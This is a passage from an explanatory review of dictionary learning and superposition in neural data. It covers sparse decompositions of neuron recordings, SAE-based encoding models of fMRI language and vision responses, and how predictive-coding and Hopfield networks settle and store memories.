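Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are a good test because they are thought to combine signals of salience (that something noteworthy has happened) and value (how much better the reward is than expected) when a reward arrives. In the data that Tolooshams and colleagues analysed, an odour predicted when a reward would come but not how large it would be. They used one kernel for the odour and two for the reward. The amplitude of one reward kernel hardly changed with reward size, while the amplitude of the other changed strongly and tracked reward size better than the number of spikes in the whole 600-millisecond window did.

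The split between the two signals is less certain than their existence. If salience is the same on every trial, moving a fixed part of the value response into the salience kernel and lowering every value amplitude to match would give exactly the same fit. The split then depends on the sparsity penalty and the ban on negative amplitudes.

Researchers have also applied DUNL to dopamine axons in the striatum while a mouse freely explored several items in a box, so there were no repeated trials to average. They expected axons in the ventral striatum to carry only value, and those in the dorsal striatum to combine it with other events, such as movement and threat. The decomposition used one kernel for the ventral striatum and two for the dorsal, in line with this hypothesis. Since researchers choose the number of kernels, the strongest support would come from showing that a second kernel improves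 predictions of new data in the dorsal striatum but not in the ventral.

### A dictionary of rules of motion

In a decomposed linear dynamical system, the dictionary contains rules for how activity changes from one moment to the next. Let x be the state of the population, usually a summary with fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The model is

x(t + 1) = (c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + …) x(t)

Each F is a matrix that turns, stretches or shrinks the state, and only a few of the coefficients c are nonzero at any time. Fitting alternates between estimating the coefficients and improving the matrices, holding the other set fixed each time.

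For example, two rules could describe how a two-dimensional state changes. F₁ leaves the state where it is, and F₂ turns it by 90 degrees. Coefficients of 0.98 on F₁ and 0.17 on F₂ turn the state by 10 degrees at each step, and coefficients of 0.94 and 0.34 turn it by 20 degrees. A coefficient of 0.9 on F₁ alone shrinks it towards zero. The same two rules can therefore describe a rotation at any speed and from any starting point. SCA would represent the rotation as two components that rise and fall in alternation, and researchers would have to work out how they are related.

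This flexibility makes the rules harder to identify. At each step the atoms are the vectors F₁x, F₂x and so on, so the dictionary changes with the state x. If F₁x and F₂x point in the same direction, the next state is not enough to tell which rule was active, and when x is close to zero, every rule predicts almost no movement. The recording therefore has to include each rule acting on several states. Input from an unrecorded brain area could also look like a change of rule, unless the model includes that input separately.

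### What each method assumes about the brain

| Method | An atom is | Sparsity means | Main assumption | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | A pattern across neurons | Each pattern is weak most of the time | Separate processes use nearly perpendicular directions and often occur apart | Mixing processes that nearly always occur together |
| DUNL | A response shape placed at one time | Events are rare | A kind of event causes the same response each time, apart from its size | Treating a response that changes shape as two signals |
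| Decomposed linear dynamical systems | A rule for changing the state | Few rules apply at once | Activity follows a small set of reusable linear rules | Treating outside input as a change of rule |

None of these assumptions refers to how the brain learned, but each method needs a different kind of recording. DUNL can work with a single neuron if its events are distinct enough. SCA needs a population. When Zimnik and colleagues used only 20 of their 124 neurons, some components became noisy and were active during both preparation and movement. Atoms that are perpendicular across the whole population can overlap by chance in a small sample. A decomposed linear dynamical system needs enough neurons to estimate the state and an unbroken record of how that state changes. Averaging over trials can blur those changes if their timing varies.

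## Looking for more features than neurons in brain data

Sparse Component Analysis cannot find more components than there are neurons, so it cannot show whether a brain area uses superposition. Neuroscientists have not settled that question. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* treats superposition as typical of biological neurons, but *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) describes it as uncertain whether brains use superposition at all. Mixed selectivity is common in the brain but is not enough to show superposition.

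Some researchers fit a dictionary directly to brain recordings. Others fit one to the activations of a network they have trained on recordings, or to those of a language or vision model whose features they then use to predict brain responses. Only the first kind of dictionary describes the brain's own activity. In the other two cases, the atoms are directions in an artificial network trained by backpropagation.

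### Why a partial recording can look like superposition

A brain area with 10,000 neurons could represent 10,000 features in perpendicular directions, each spread over the whole population. The area would then have mixed selectivity without superposition. In a recording of 100 of those neurons, every feature would still have a small effect, but 10,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 100 dimensions. Two features that are perpendicular in the full population would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√100, or 0.1, in the recording.

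Most recordings cover a tiny part of a brain area, so a dictionary could correctly find more features than recorded neurons even if the whole area has no more features than neurons.

Recording more neurons could help distinguish these possibilities. The number of features found should keep growing with the number of neurons recorded if each feature has its own neuron, but should level off once the recording is large enough to separate the features if they are spread across the area. To show superposition, the number of features would have to level off above the total number of neurons in the area, so a small nervous system is the most practical place to try.

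### Dictionaries fitted to visual responses

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues looked for directions in visual cortex that are easier to interpret than single neurons. Their interpretability index is the average visual similarity between the five images that most activate a neuron or direction, measured with an image-recognition network. A neuron that responds only to cats therefore scores higher than one that responds to both cats and cars.

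They also simulated a task from experiments with people. The simulated participant sees the nine images that most activate a neuron. It then guesses which of two new images also activates the neuron, choosing the one closest to any of the nine. For neurons in the early layers of an image network, these choices matched those of real people with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later layers. This is a concern for the brain data, because two of the three recordings came from high-level visual cortex, which is usually compared with late layers.

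Klindt and colleagues found directions using K-means, which groups images that evoke similar activity and takes the centre of each group as a direction. This amounts to a dictionary with exactly one active atom per image. They tried an SAE only on an artificial network, where its directions were more interpretable than single neurons but less so than those from K-means. The average interpretability index was −0.0188 for the best SAE and −0.0159 for K-means, in arbitrary units where higher is better.

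| Recording | Images | Result for the K-means directions |
|---|---|---|
| 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques | 447 faces and 932 other objects | Easier to predict than single sites, with groups for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and characters |
| 159 neurons in a face area of macaques | 2,100 human and monkey faces | Easier to predict than single neurons |
| fMRI of more than 16 brain areas in eight people | 9,000–10,000 per person | Easier to predict than single voxels in every area of the one person tested |

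Klindt and colleagues show these gains in graphs without giving numerical effect sizes. They describe the gain in the first recording as at least as large as the gain in their artificial network.

The second recording came from a study that had reached a different conclusion, that individual neurons matched some of the factors found by 400 networks trained to describe faces using a few independent factors. Klindt and colleagues confirmed the match but found that their multi-neuron directions matched the factors even better. Both results could be true if the code lines up only roughly with individual neurons.

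A direction could be more interpretable than a neuron for reasons other than superposition. The features might be perpendicular but rotated away from the neurons' axes. A direction also pools many noisy measurements, so its top five images are less likely to be due to noise. In the fMRI data, the K-means directions were more consistent than voxels across people and recording sessions, but pooling could also explain this. A fairer comparison would average each neuron's responses over enough repeats to make them as reliable as the directions.

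Klindt and colleagues also found that directions beat neurons even in untrained versions of their artificial networks, so this advantage is poor evidence of learning. The kind of feature found may be better evidence, because training changed what the directions responded to, from simple properties such as colour towards object categories.

Klindt and colleagues added together the activity of every pair of neurons. Most sums were harder to interpret than the better neuron alone, but a minority were easier. This search has a similar weakness, because 449 sites give 100,576 pairs and some of their sums would seem easier to interpret by chance.

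*NLDisco*, by Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, offers software that fits sparse encoder-decoder networks directly to neural recordings. According to the abstract of *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* (2025), the software recovered the known features in synthetic validation data. This is a necessary test, but a brain recording may not be a sparse sum of features at all.

### Too few neurons, too few samples and too much noise

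The macaque recording with 449 sites and 1,379 images contains 619,171 numbers. Fitting a dictionary with twice as many atoms as sites would require estimating 898 atoms with 449 entries each, or 403,202 numbers, in addition to the codes. If ten atoms were active for each image, each atom would be active for only about 15 images on average.

If ten atoms were active at a time, Bricken and colleagues' eight billion vectors would give each of their 4,096 atoms about 20 million examples. A data set of that size is not unusual in work on language models, and the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained on up to billions of tokens. Collecting eight billion vectors from a brain in 25-millisecond bins would take more than six years of continuous recording, and neighbouring bins would be far from independent.

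The number of neurons also limits how many features a dictionary can separate. In compressed sensing, the number of measurements needed, here neurons, is proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For 1,000 features with ten active, k log(n/k) is about 46, so a recording of 100 neurons might be enough, depending on the constant. For 10,000 features with 50 active, it is about 265, and 100 neurons would probably be too few. Nobody knows how many features a brain area has or how many are active at once, so researchers cannot tell in advance whether they have recorded enough neurons.

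Noise makes both problems worse. Suppose 20 neurons each fire an average of five spikes in the counting window, and a feature adds one spike to each. If their counts vary independently with a variance of five, the feature adds 20 spikes to a total whose standard deviation is 10. A cutoff at 20 extra spikes would miss the feature half the time, and with a dictionary of 1,000 such atoms it would still produce about 23 false detections per image, which could easily exceed the number of features present.

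Showing each image four times and averaging the responses would halve the noise and nearly eliminate the false detections, but in a session of fixed length it would cut the number of different images by three quarters. Averaging over neurons or repeats helps less when they share noise, for example from changes in the animal's alertness.

fMRI has its own version of the problem. Longon and colleagues used one of the largest data sets available, in which four people each saw 10,000 images three times, and still judged that there was too little voxel data to train a reliable SAE on the brain. Each voxel also pools a great many neurons, so even a successful dictionary could show only that features outnumber voxels.

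### A dictionary inside a decoder of mouse activity

Combining recordings from many animals can ease the shortage of data. Each animal has different neurons, so a single dictionary cannot be fitted directly to the combined recordings, but a network can learn to map them into a shared space. POYO+ is a transformer, the type of network used for language models, that predicts what a mouse is seeing and doing from calcium imaging, a fluorescent measure of neural activity. It was trained on recordings from 256 mice in the Allen Brain Observatory.

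In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) fitted an SAE with 192 atoms to the 64-dimensional output of the model's last attention layer. With 20 atoms active at a time, the SAE reconstructed that output with an R² of 0.885. When they inserted the SAE into the model, its accuracy at identifying the direction of a moving striped pattern fell from about 45% to just over 40% (chance is 12.5%). Accuracy for the pattern's temporal frequency fell by a similar amount, and the R² for running speed fell from about 0.57 to 0.52.

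The atoms were more selective than the original dimensions. The patterns came in 40 combinations of direction and frequency, and the median atom responded to 40% of them, compared with 90% for the median dimension. Sparsity alone should narrow responses somewhat, as Benson and colleagues found with random atoms fitted to satellite data, so a comparison with a random dictionary would be useful here too.

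These atoms describe features of POYO+, which need not be features of the mouse's cortex. For example, Freeman and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often use the atoms to distinguish recordings of VIP cells from recordings of SST cells, two types of inhibitory neuron that researchers label genetically in different mice. The mouse has no reason to represent which type was recorded. Atoms for direction and frequency are unsurprising, because POYO+ had been trained to predict both.

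The model could still help neuroscientists form hypotheses. Freeman and colleagues found in eight separately trained SAEs that atoms associated with VIP cells had more negative weights for the direction of movement than those associated with SST cells, in line with earlier work on how the two cell types respond. Deleting atoms can show which ones the model uses, but claims about the cortex would need to be tested there. The dictionary is also not evidence of superposition in the mouse, because the researchers decided in advance that it would have three times as many atoms as dimensions.

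### Using language-model features to predict brain responses

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a description of what a person sees or hears. For language, researchers usually run the text that the person reads or hears through a language model and fit a linear map from the language model's activity to each voxel. These predictions can be accurate, but the fitted weights are hard to interpret if the language model's features are in superposition.

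The three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane show why. Suppose they stand for the concepts of time, space and number. Because the three directions add up to zero, a voxel's responses to the three concepts under any linear map from the plane must also add up to zero. If its response to time is 1, its responses to space and number must average −1/2, so the map cannot describe a voxel that responds only to time. A sparse code with a separate entry for each concept can describe that voxel with weights of 1, 0 and 0.

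Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, applied this idea to fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They converted word embeddings into a larger set of sparse, non-negative concept atoms. The resulting model predicted brain activity as well as conventional dense models did, and they used its weights to separate overlapping maps of time, space and number in the cortex.

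Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used features that depend on a word's context as well as the word itself. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The researchers ran the sentences through Gemma-2-2B, converted its 2,304-dimensional activity into about 32,000 SAE features, and averaged each feature over the sentence. They added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are, as a separate predictor, and called the combined method an Augmented Sparse Encoding Model.

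An average of 18 SAE features per voxel predicted responses about as well as the full dense activity, and better than several earlier interpretable methods, including Zeng and Gallant's. Surprisal alone was enough to predict the responses of voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but predicting those of voxels tuned to abstract or concrete meaning also required the language features. The method selected a scenery feature for 156 of the 160 voxels tuned to abstract meaning. Selected features can have negative weights, so this feature may be useful because scenery lowers the response of these voxels. The method also interpreted a group of voxels that earlier work had left unexplained as responding to content about people.

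There are many more candidate features than sentences. With five-fold cross-validation, the researchers chose features using 160 sentences at a time. If 32,000 candidates were independent and unrelated to a voxel, the best of them would still correlate with it at about 0.3 by chance. Testing on the remaining sentences keeps such chance correlations from inflating the measured accuracy, but the method may still pick the wrong feature from several correlated ones. Agreement between the eight people is limited evidence for the chosen features because they all heard the same sentences. Lepori and colleagues did repeat part of the analysis on two independent data sets.

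Two of the frequently selected features can be misinterpreted because averaging them over a sentence turned them into measures of sentence length. Both are active only on the first token, so their average is four times as high for a 5-token sentence as for a 20-token one.

Lepori and colleagues used an SAE whose features come in nested groups, from general to very specific, and found that the general ones predicted brain activity best. They see this as a sign of a deeper correspondence between brains and language models. The small number of sentences may contribute to the result, because a feature present in 1% of the 200 sentences would appear in only two, too few to link it reliably to a voxel.

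Longon and colleagues did something similar for vision, replacing the activity of two image-recognition networks with SAE codes. This improved linear predictions of responses in human visual cortex by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for the other. They argue that the SAEs separated features that the networks held in superposition, but acknowledge that the SAEs might have built new representations instead. Either way, the method left the brain data unchanged, so the improvement is better evidence about the image networks than about the brain.

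### Evidence that neurons have features of their own

In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, researchers imaged a dense population of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake macaques. For a typical natural image, only about 0.5% of neurons responded at more than half their maximum. Dictionary learning would probably return many neurons this selective as features, unchanged. Their selectivity also makes sampling harder, because if strong responses were independent, a recording of 100 such neurons would contain no strong responses for about 60% of images.

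Other recordings from macaques gave more mixed results. Researchers modelled the responses of 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway, and predicted how each would respond to 1.2 million images. The neurons ranged continuously from highly selective to broadly responsive, and 168 V4 neurons fell on the less selective side of the researchers' cutoff. These neurons typically became more active for one recognisable kind of image and less active for another.

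Two features that push one neuron in opposite directions resemble the opposed pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, so this pattern is compatible with superposition. But different neurons partly shared the same features, so counting each neuron's features separately would overstate the total. For example, if dots excite one neuron and curves suppress it, and a second neuron has the opposite preferences, the two neurons have two features between them, not four.

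Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give another reason for doubt. Neurons have very similar tuning across individuals and species, from cells in V1 to cells that respond to faces, which suggests that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons. The other features could still be in superposition. The toy model also allowed the most important features to have their own dimensions while less important ones shared. Experimenters may also notice a strongly selective neuron more readily than one that responds weakly to many things.

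Neuroscientists often compare two brains, or a brain and a network, by checking whether pairs of stimuli that evoke similar responses in one also do so in the other. Liu and colleagues' main result is that if two systems hold the same n features in different random mixtures across m neurons each, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n). For 100 neurons and 1,000 features it is about 0.09, even though the features are identical. As a test, one can fit a sparse code to each system and compare the codes, which should raise the score. The score rose on artificial data, and one vision model's SAE codes usually predicted another model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did.

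The same improvement between two animals would suggest superposition, but partial recordings could produce it without superposition. If two animals each had 1,000 neurons and 1,000 perpendicular features, arranged differently in each brain, recording 100 neurons from each would give an expected score of about 0.1, almost the same as before. Liu and colleagues tested only artificial networks, and they leave open whether brain activity fits the sparse linear model and whether good enough SAEs are available for it.

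### Compressed signals between brain areas

In 2010 Isely, Hillar and Sommer proposed that the brain itself does something like sparse dictionary learning when one area communicates with another. Connections between areas can have far fewer fibres than the sending area has neurons. According to *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, about 100 million photoreceptors in the eye feed one million fibres in the optic nerve, and signals from the cortex to the basal ganglia converge by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

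In the proposal, the fibres carry a compressed mixture of the sender's activity, and the receiving area learns a dictionary for that mixture. The receiving area could then recover the sender's sparse code without information about how the fibres had mixed it, as in the experiment Hillar and Sommer describe with randomly compressed image patches.

If the proposal is right, superposition should appear in the fibres between areas. Neurons in the receiving area could each represent one feature, as the sparse responses in V1 suggest, even though their input carries more features than it has fibres. Recording both sides of a connection could test this. A dictionary fitted to the fibres' activity should have more atoms than there are fibres, and the activity of individual neurons in the receiving area should match its codes.

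A bottleneck alone is weak evidence for the idea, because there are other ways to fit a signal into fewer fibres. The cells that send the eye's output to the brain each cover a small patch of the image, and they remove much of what neighbouring patches have in common. They also discard fine detail, especially away from the centre of gaze, and no sparse code in the receiving area could recover it.

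## Energy-based and predictive-coding networks

We know the equations that produce an energy-based network's activity, unlike those for a brain, so we can work out much of what a dictionary would find before fitting it. What it finds depends mostly on which units we record and when we record them as the network settles.

### How a predictive-coding network settles and learns

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, study a version in which predictions run from the input upward. Write xₗ for the activity of layer l, Wₗ for the weights from that layer to the next, and f for the function that each unit applies to its activity before passing it on. The prediction error at layer l and the energy of the whole network are

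εₗ = xₗ − Wₗ₋₁ f(xₗ₋₁)
E = ½ Σₗ ‖εₗ‖²

During training, researchers fix the input layer at an example and the output layer at the correct answer. The activity of the layers in between then moves downhill on the energy:

change in xₗ ∝ −εₗ + f′(xₗ) ∘ Wₗᵀεₗ₊₁

where ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The first term pulls a layer towards the prediction it receives, and the second moves it in whatever direction reduces the error in the next layer. Once the activity has settled, the weights change:

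change in Wₗ ∝ εₗ₊₁ f(xₗ)ᵀ

Each weight changes in proportion to the activity at one end of the connection and the error at the other. If the network has separate units for activity and error, called value units and error units, this rule is local and Hebbian.

Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Their network for this has one input unit, one hidden unit and two outputs, and every weight starts at 1. If the units are linear and the outputs are free, the hidden unit and both outputs settle at 1. If we fix the sound output at 0 and the smell output at 1, the energy for hidden activity h is

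½[(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²]

which is lowest at h = 2/3. The smell output now has an error of +1/3, so learning strengthens its connection while weakening the other two. Backpropagation keeps h at 1 and finds no error in the smell, so it leaves that connection alone, but it still weakens the shared connection from the input. With a learning rate of 0.2, the bear's next expectation of salmon falls to 0.80 under backpropagation and only to 0.97 under predictive coding. Backpropagation does correct the expected sound faster, to 0.64 compared with 0.85.

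### When the units are already the code

In the older form of predictive coding, each layer predicts the one below it. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, write the energy for a single layer of units r that predicts an image I through weights U as

‖I − f(Ur)‖²/σ² + g(r) + h(U)

Here σ² is the noise variance, and g and h are penalties that express prior assumptions about the activity and the weights. If f is the identity and g is the sum of absolute values, the first two terms are the sparse coding objective, with r as the code and U as the dictionary. The third term keeps the weights from growing, and Lian and Burkitt show that fixing the length of every atom has the same effect. Olshausen and Field's model is therefore a predictive-coding network with one layer of value units and a sparsity prior. Those units already hold the sparse code, so an SAE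 fitted to them would have no features left to separate.

This correspondence depends on the prior. For example, suppose a network has three atoms, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and receives the input (1, 0). With a weak penalty on the absolute values of its activities, it settles close to the code (1, 0, 0). With a weak penalty on their squares, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, it settles close to (0.58, 0.35, 0.35), because spreading the activity over several units lowers the sum of squares. Jiang and Rao note that on natural images a Gaussian prior gives receptive fields that cover more of the image than a sparse prior does.

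With squared penalties on both activity and weights, the individual units of a linear layer have no special meaning. For any rotation R, replacing r by Rr and U by URᵀ leaves the prediction Ur and both penalties unchanged, so the energy is the same for every rotated set of axes.

A deeper network adds a term for the difference between r and the prediction from the layer above. This term is also a sum of squares, so it pulls r towards the prediction without favouring zeros. If the layer above predicts that many units are active, many will be. Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately makes the units' axes special again, but it does not make the activity sparse. For that, the designer has to add a sparsity penalty at every level, as in Sparse Deep Predictive Coding, a hierarchical model of images described in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized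 Inference* (2026). Most networks built to compete with backpropagation, including the one in the bear example, have no such penalty. Their units can be as polysemantic as those of a language model, in which case a dictionary can separate the features that each unit mixes.

### Value units, error units and the path to the settled state

A dictionary can be fitted to a network's value units, which represent the input, or to its error units, which carry what the network has failed to predict. Suppose a one-layer sparse network receives an image made of 2a₁, where a₁ is one of its atoms, plus a blemish v that overlaps with none of them. The value units settle at about 2 for the first atom and 0 for the rest, which leaves roughly v in the error units. Over many images, a dictionary fitted to the errors would contain common patterns that the network fails to predict. It might also contain faint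 copies of features that the network did predict, because the sparsity penalty holds the code slightly below its correct value. If the penalty has a slope of 0.1, the first unit settles at 1.9 and the errors are v + 0.1a₁.

Error units are less informative when each layer predicts the one above it. If the output is not fixed, every layer can match its prediction exactly, so all the errors are zero even when the network's answer is wrong. The error units become active only when the output is fixed to the correct answer, so a dictionary learned from their activity would represent kinds of mistake.

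This distinction could also matter for brains. Jiang and Rao review recordings from the visual cortex of running mice, in which some neurons respond when the scene's movement does not match the animal's own. A dictionary fitted to a mixed recording could contain some atoms for things present and others for things unexpected. An atom that signals that an object was not predicted might be mistaken for a detector of that object.

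The units active before the network settles can differ from those active afterward. In the three-atom example, if the activity starts at zero, the first step makes it proportional to the input's overlaps with the atoms, which are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Competition silences the second and third units only later. A dictionary fitted to early activity would therefore be fitted to three active units, whereas the settled state has one. Jiang and Rao point out that this first step is the same calculation as in an ordinary feedforward layer.

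In many trained predictive-coding networks, activity barely changes during settling, so there is little settling path to study. Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, trained a predictive-coding network with 2.1 million parameters to classify small photographs. The network starts from an ordinary forward pass and then settles for 13 steps. During settling, the average unit's activity changed by between 0.0002 and 0.002, depending on the layer, and the energy fell by 0.08%. In networks whose predictions run upward, the settled state matches the forward pass exactly when the output is free. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses this equivalence to switch the same model between backpropagation and predictive coding. Researchers could record such a network and fit an SAE to it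 as they would for any feedforward network.

They should not mix these recordings with activity from training. In the bear's network, supplying the answer moved the hidden unit from 1 to 2/3, so its activity then depended on the answer as well as the input. A dictionary fitted to such states might find atoms for the correct label that never become active when the network infers the label from the input alone.

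### How much the features differ from those of backpropagation

Song and colleagues found that predictive coding learned faster than backpropagation when training used one example at a time, and forgot less when training alternated between two tasks. We cannot infer from these differences in performance whether the hidden layers represent different features. The proposed reason for the reduced forgetting is that when learning changes some weights, others change to compensate, so that correct outputs stay correct. It is therefore worth checking whether hidden activity shifts while behaviour remains stable, because an old dictionary would then stop fitting.

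In very wide networks, predictive coding and backpropagation should learn nearly the same features. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, analysed linear networks that settle fully before each weight change. With one hidden layer and one output, predictive coding follows the gradient of the squared error divided by 1 + ‖w‖², where w contains the effective (scaled) output weights. If the weights are scaled so that learning stays stable while the features still change, this divisor approaches 1 as the network gets wider. For deep residual networks, in which each layer adds to a running total, the relative difference between the predictive-coding and backpropagation gradients shrinks at least in proportion to depth divided by width. Experiments with wide convolutional networks and transformers also showed close agreement.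 Networks that start with the same weights and follow nearly the same gradient should end up with nearly the same activity, and so with nearly the same dictionary.

Networks of practical size can be far from this limit. *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) compared several predictive-coding methods with backpropagation over one epoch of training. For every method, the alignment between its weight changes and those of backpropagation stayed below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows large differences in narrow or deep networks. Different updates can still produce similar features, so the comparison has to include the activity of the trained networks.

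Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) made such a comparison indirectly in *Local learning is all you need*, by testing how closely networks resemble the human visual cortex. Their networks are stacks of recurrent autoencoders that predict the next moments of a video. In the local version, gradients cannot pass between levels, although each level still learns by gradient descent, and the network does not settle by minimising an energy function. The researchers compared the networks' responses to 515 images with fMRI responses in seven visual regions. The local version matched the brain significantly better than two standard vision networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and was never significantly worse. Two versions that let gradients pass between levels were significantly better than the same two networks in 16 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. By this measure, it made little difference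 whether learning was local.

The difference was larger for two versions that subtracted each prediction from the input and passed on the remainder, as in classical predictive coding. They did significantly worse than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons, mostly because they matched higher visual areas poorly. This is some evidence that a network passing on error-like signals represents images differently from one passing on the signals themselves. In three of the seven regions, the local version's top-down predictions also explained more of the brain response missed by its bottom-up activity than the backpropagation version's did. None of these scores identifies individual features, and two networks with different features could score equally well.

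An August 2026 correction to *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) withdrew the paper's conclusion that predictive coding preserves more of the structure found in primary visual cortex than backpropagation does. A software defect had normalised the two networks' activity differently. With the defect fixed, similarity to the brain fell by 0.040 with predictive coding and by 0.031 with backpropagation. Even the corrected results are weak evidence about predictive coding as a method, because the first layer's weights had changed by only about 2% and the third layer's had not changed. An SAE would be just as sensitive to a difference in normalisation.

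### Reading the energy instead of the activity

Cacioli tested whether the energy of an energy-based network indicates how likely the network is to be correct. The probe fixes the output at each of the ten possible classes in turn, lets the network settle, and records the energy. The class with the lowest energy is the probe's answer, and the gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies is its confidence. Cacioli compared this probe with softmax, the standard formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities, using the gap between the two highest probabilities as confidence.

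The table gives the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Network | Energy probe | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, 25 epochs | 0.766 | 0.871 |
| Predictive coding, trained with noisy settling | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| The same, with weight changes averaged along the path | 0.754 | 0.831 |
| Backpropagation, with a decoder added afterwards | 0.767 | 0.777 |

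Cacioli's explanation is that settling barely moves the hidden layers, so the energy for a class depends mainly on how far the last hidden layer is from the activity that the class predicts. Training makes this distance small for the correct class, so differences in energy between classes roughly follow the differences in log-probability that softmax already provides. The lower layers add a term to the energy that training does not tie to correctness, which makes the probe worse.

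The derivation is approximate, and the experiments used one random seed and 1,280 test images. "Reduce to softmax" describes the last row of the table well, but not the first, where the probe chose the correct class 69.9% of the time and softmax 78.2%. Cacioli also excludes networks whose activity changes a lot while settling. The result is evidence against one way of using the energy, which yields a single number per class. It provides little evidence about whether the hidden activity, with hundreds or thousands of numbers per image, contains features that a dictionary could separate.

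### Hopfield networks store a sum but settle on one memory

A Hopfield network is an energy-based network that stores patterns and completes them from partial or corrupted cues. Each of its N units is either +1 or −1. If sᵢ is the state of unit i and Jᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, the energy is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

with the sum over all pairs of different units. Units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its summed input, and every switch lowers the energy until the network comes to rest. To store patterns ξ¹, ξ² and so on, the classical rule adds up one contribution from each:

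Jᵢⱼ = (1/N)(ξ¹ᵢξ¹ⱼ + ξ²ᵢξ²ⱼ + …)

The weights are therefore a sum over all the memories, but the network normally settles into just one of them. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and started the network from one pattern with 28% of its units flipped. The overlap between two states is the average product of their corresponding units, so it is 1 for identical states and near 0 for unrelated ones. As the network settled, its overlap with the original pattern rose from 0.44 to 1.

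A sufficiently large dictionary fitted to such settled states would return whole memories, with one atom active at a time. If the memories were faces, each face would have its own atom, and there would be no atom for glasses even if half the faces wore them. The dictionary would be a lookup table, as in the earlier example with ten on-off features, but here the network's purpose is well understood. The classical Hopfield network can hold only about 0.138N random patterns, or 138 for 1,000 units, so the dictionary would list fewer memories than the network has units. Newer versions with steeper energy functions can store far more patterns than they have units, so their dictionaries could be heavily overcomplete even though the network never combines two items.

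Hopfield networks do have resting states that combine memories, but they do not combine them by addition. The simplest takes a majority vote among three memories at every unit:

s = sign(ξ¹ + ξ² + ξ³)

For random patterns, each of the three memories agrees with the majority at three quarters of the units and disagrees at one quarter, so its overlap with the mixture is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The mixture's energy is about −3N/8, higher than the −N/2 of a pure memory, but the network can still settle in that mixed state.

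The best approximation of this state as a sum of the three memories gives each a coefficient of 1/2. At units where all three memories are +1, the sum is 3/2, and where two are +1 and one is −1, it is 1/2. The true state is 1 in both cases. The exact formula is

s = ½(ξ¹ + ξ² + ξ³ − ξ¹ξ²ξ³)

where the last term multiplies the three patterns unit by unit. This product is nearly perpendicular to each of the memories and accounts for a quarter of the activity's variance, so no weighted sum of the memories can reproduce it. A dictionary with a spare atom would do better to give the mixture an atom of its own, which reconstructs it perfectly with one active entry instead of imperfectly with three. Someone reading the dictionary could then mistake the mixture for a fourth memory.

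Hopfield networks can have a great many mixture states. Gayrard (2026) proved in *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks* that mixtures of an odd number of memories are resting states of large classical networks, as long as the number of memories is at most a certain constant times N/ln N. Some mixtures overlap unequally with their memories. For example, one mixture of five memories has overlaps of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. With 100 memories, there are 161,700 ways to choose three. This count does not measure how often a network reaches a mixture, which depends on where it starts, so a dictionary should use settled states reached from realistic cues.

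The plain sum reappears one step earlier, in the input that each unit receives before taking its sign. Apart from a small correction, the vector of summed inputs is

m¹ξ¹ + m²ξ² + m³ξ³ + …

where m¹ is the current state's overlap with the first memory, and so on. In the three-memory mixture this is ½(ξ¹ + ξ² + ξ³) plus small contributions from unrelated memories. A dictionary fitted to summed inputs, recorded from many mixed or partly corrupted cues, would therefore have a better chance of recovering the separate memories than one fitted to the units' outputs. The contributions of unrelated memories are not exactly zero. With 400 units, each typically has an overlap of about 0.05, and with many memories this background could hide a weak component.

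### Energy-based language models that use backpropagation

Some recent language models use an energy to produce their answers but learn by backpropagation. An energy-based transformer assigns an energy to each candidate prediction and improves the prediction by lowering its energy step by step. Training backpropagates errors through those steps. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2026) changed the standard GPT design as little as possible so that each step moves the tokens' vectors across an energy landscape. They proved that this movement is gradient descent under some conditions, although the models that satisfy those conditions are not necessarily the best. NRGPT performed well on Shakespeare, nested list operations and web text.

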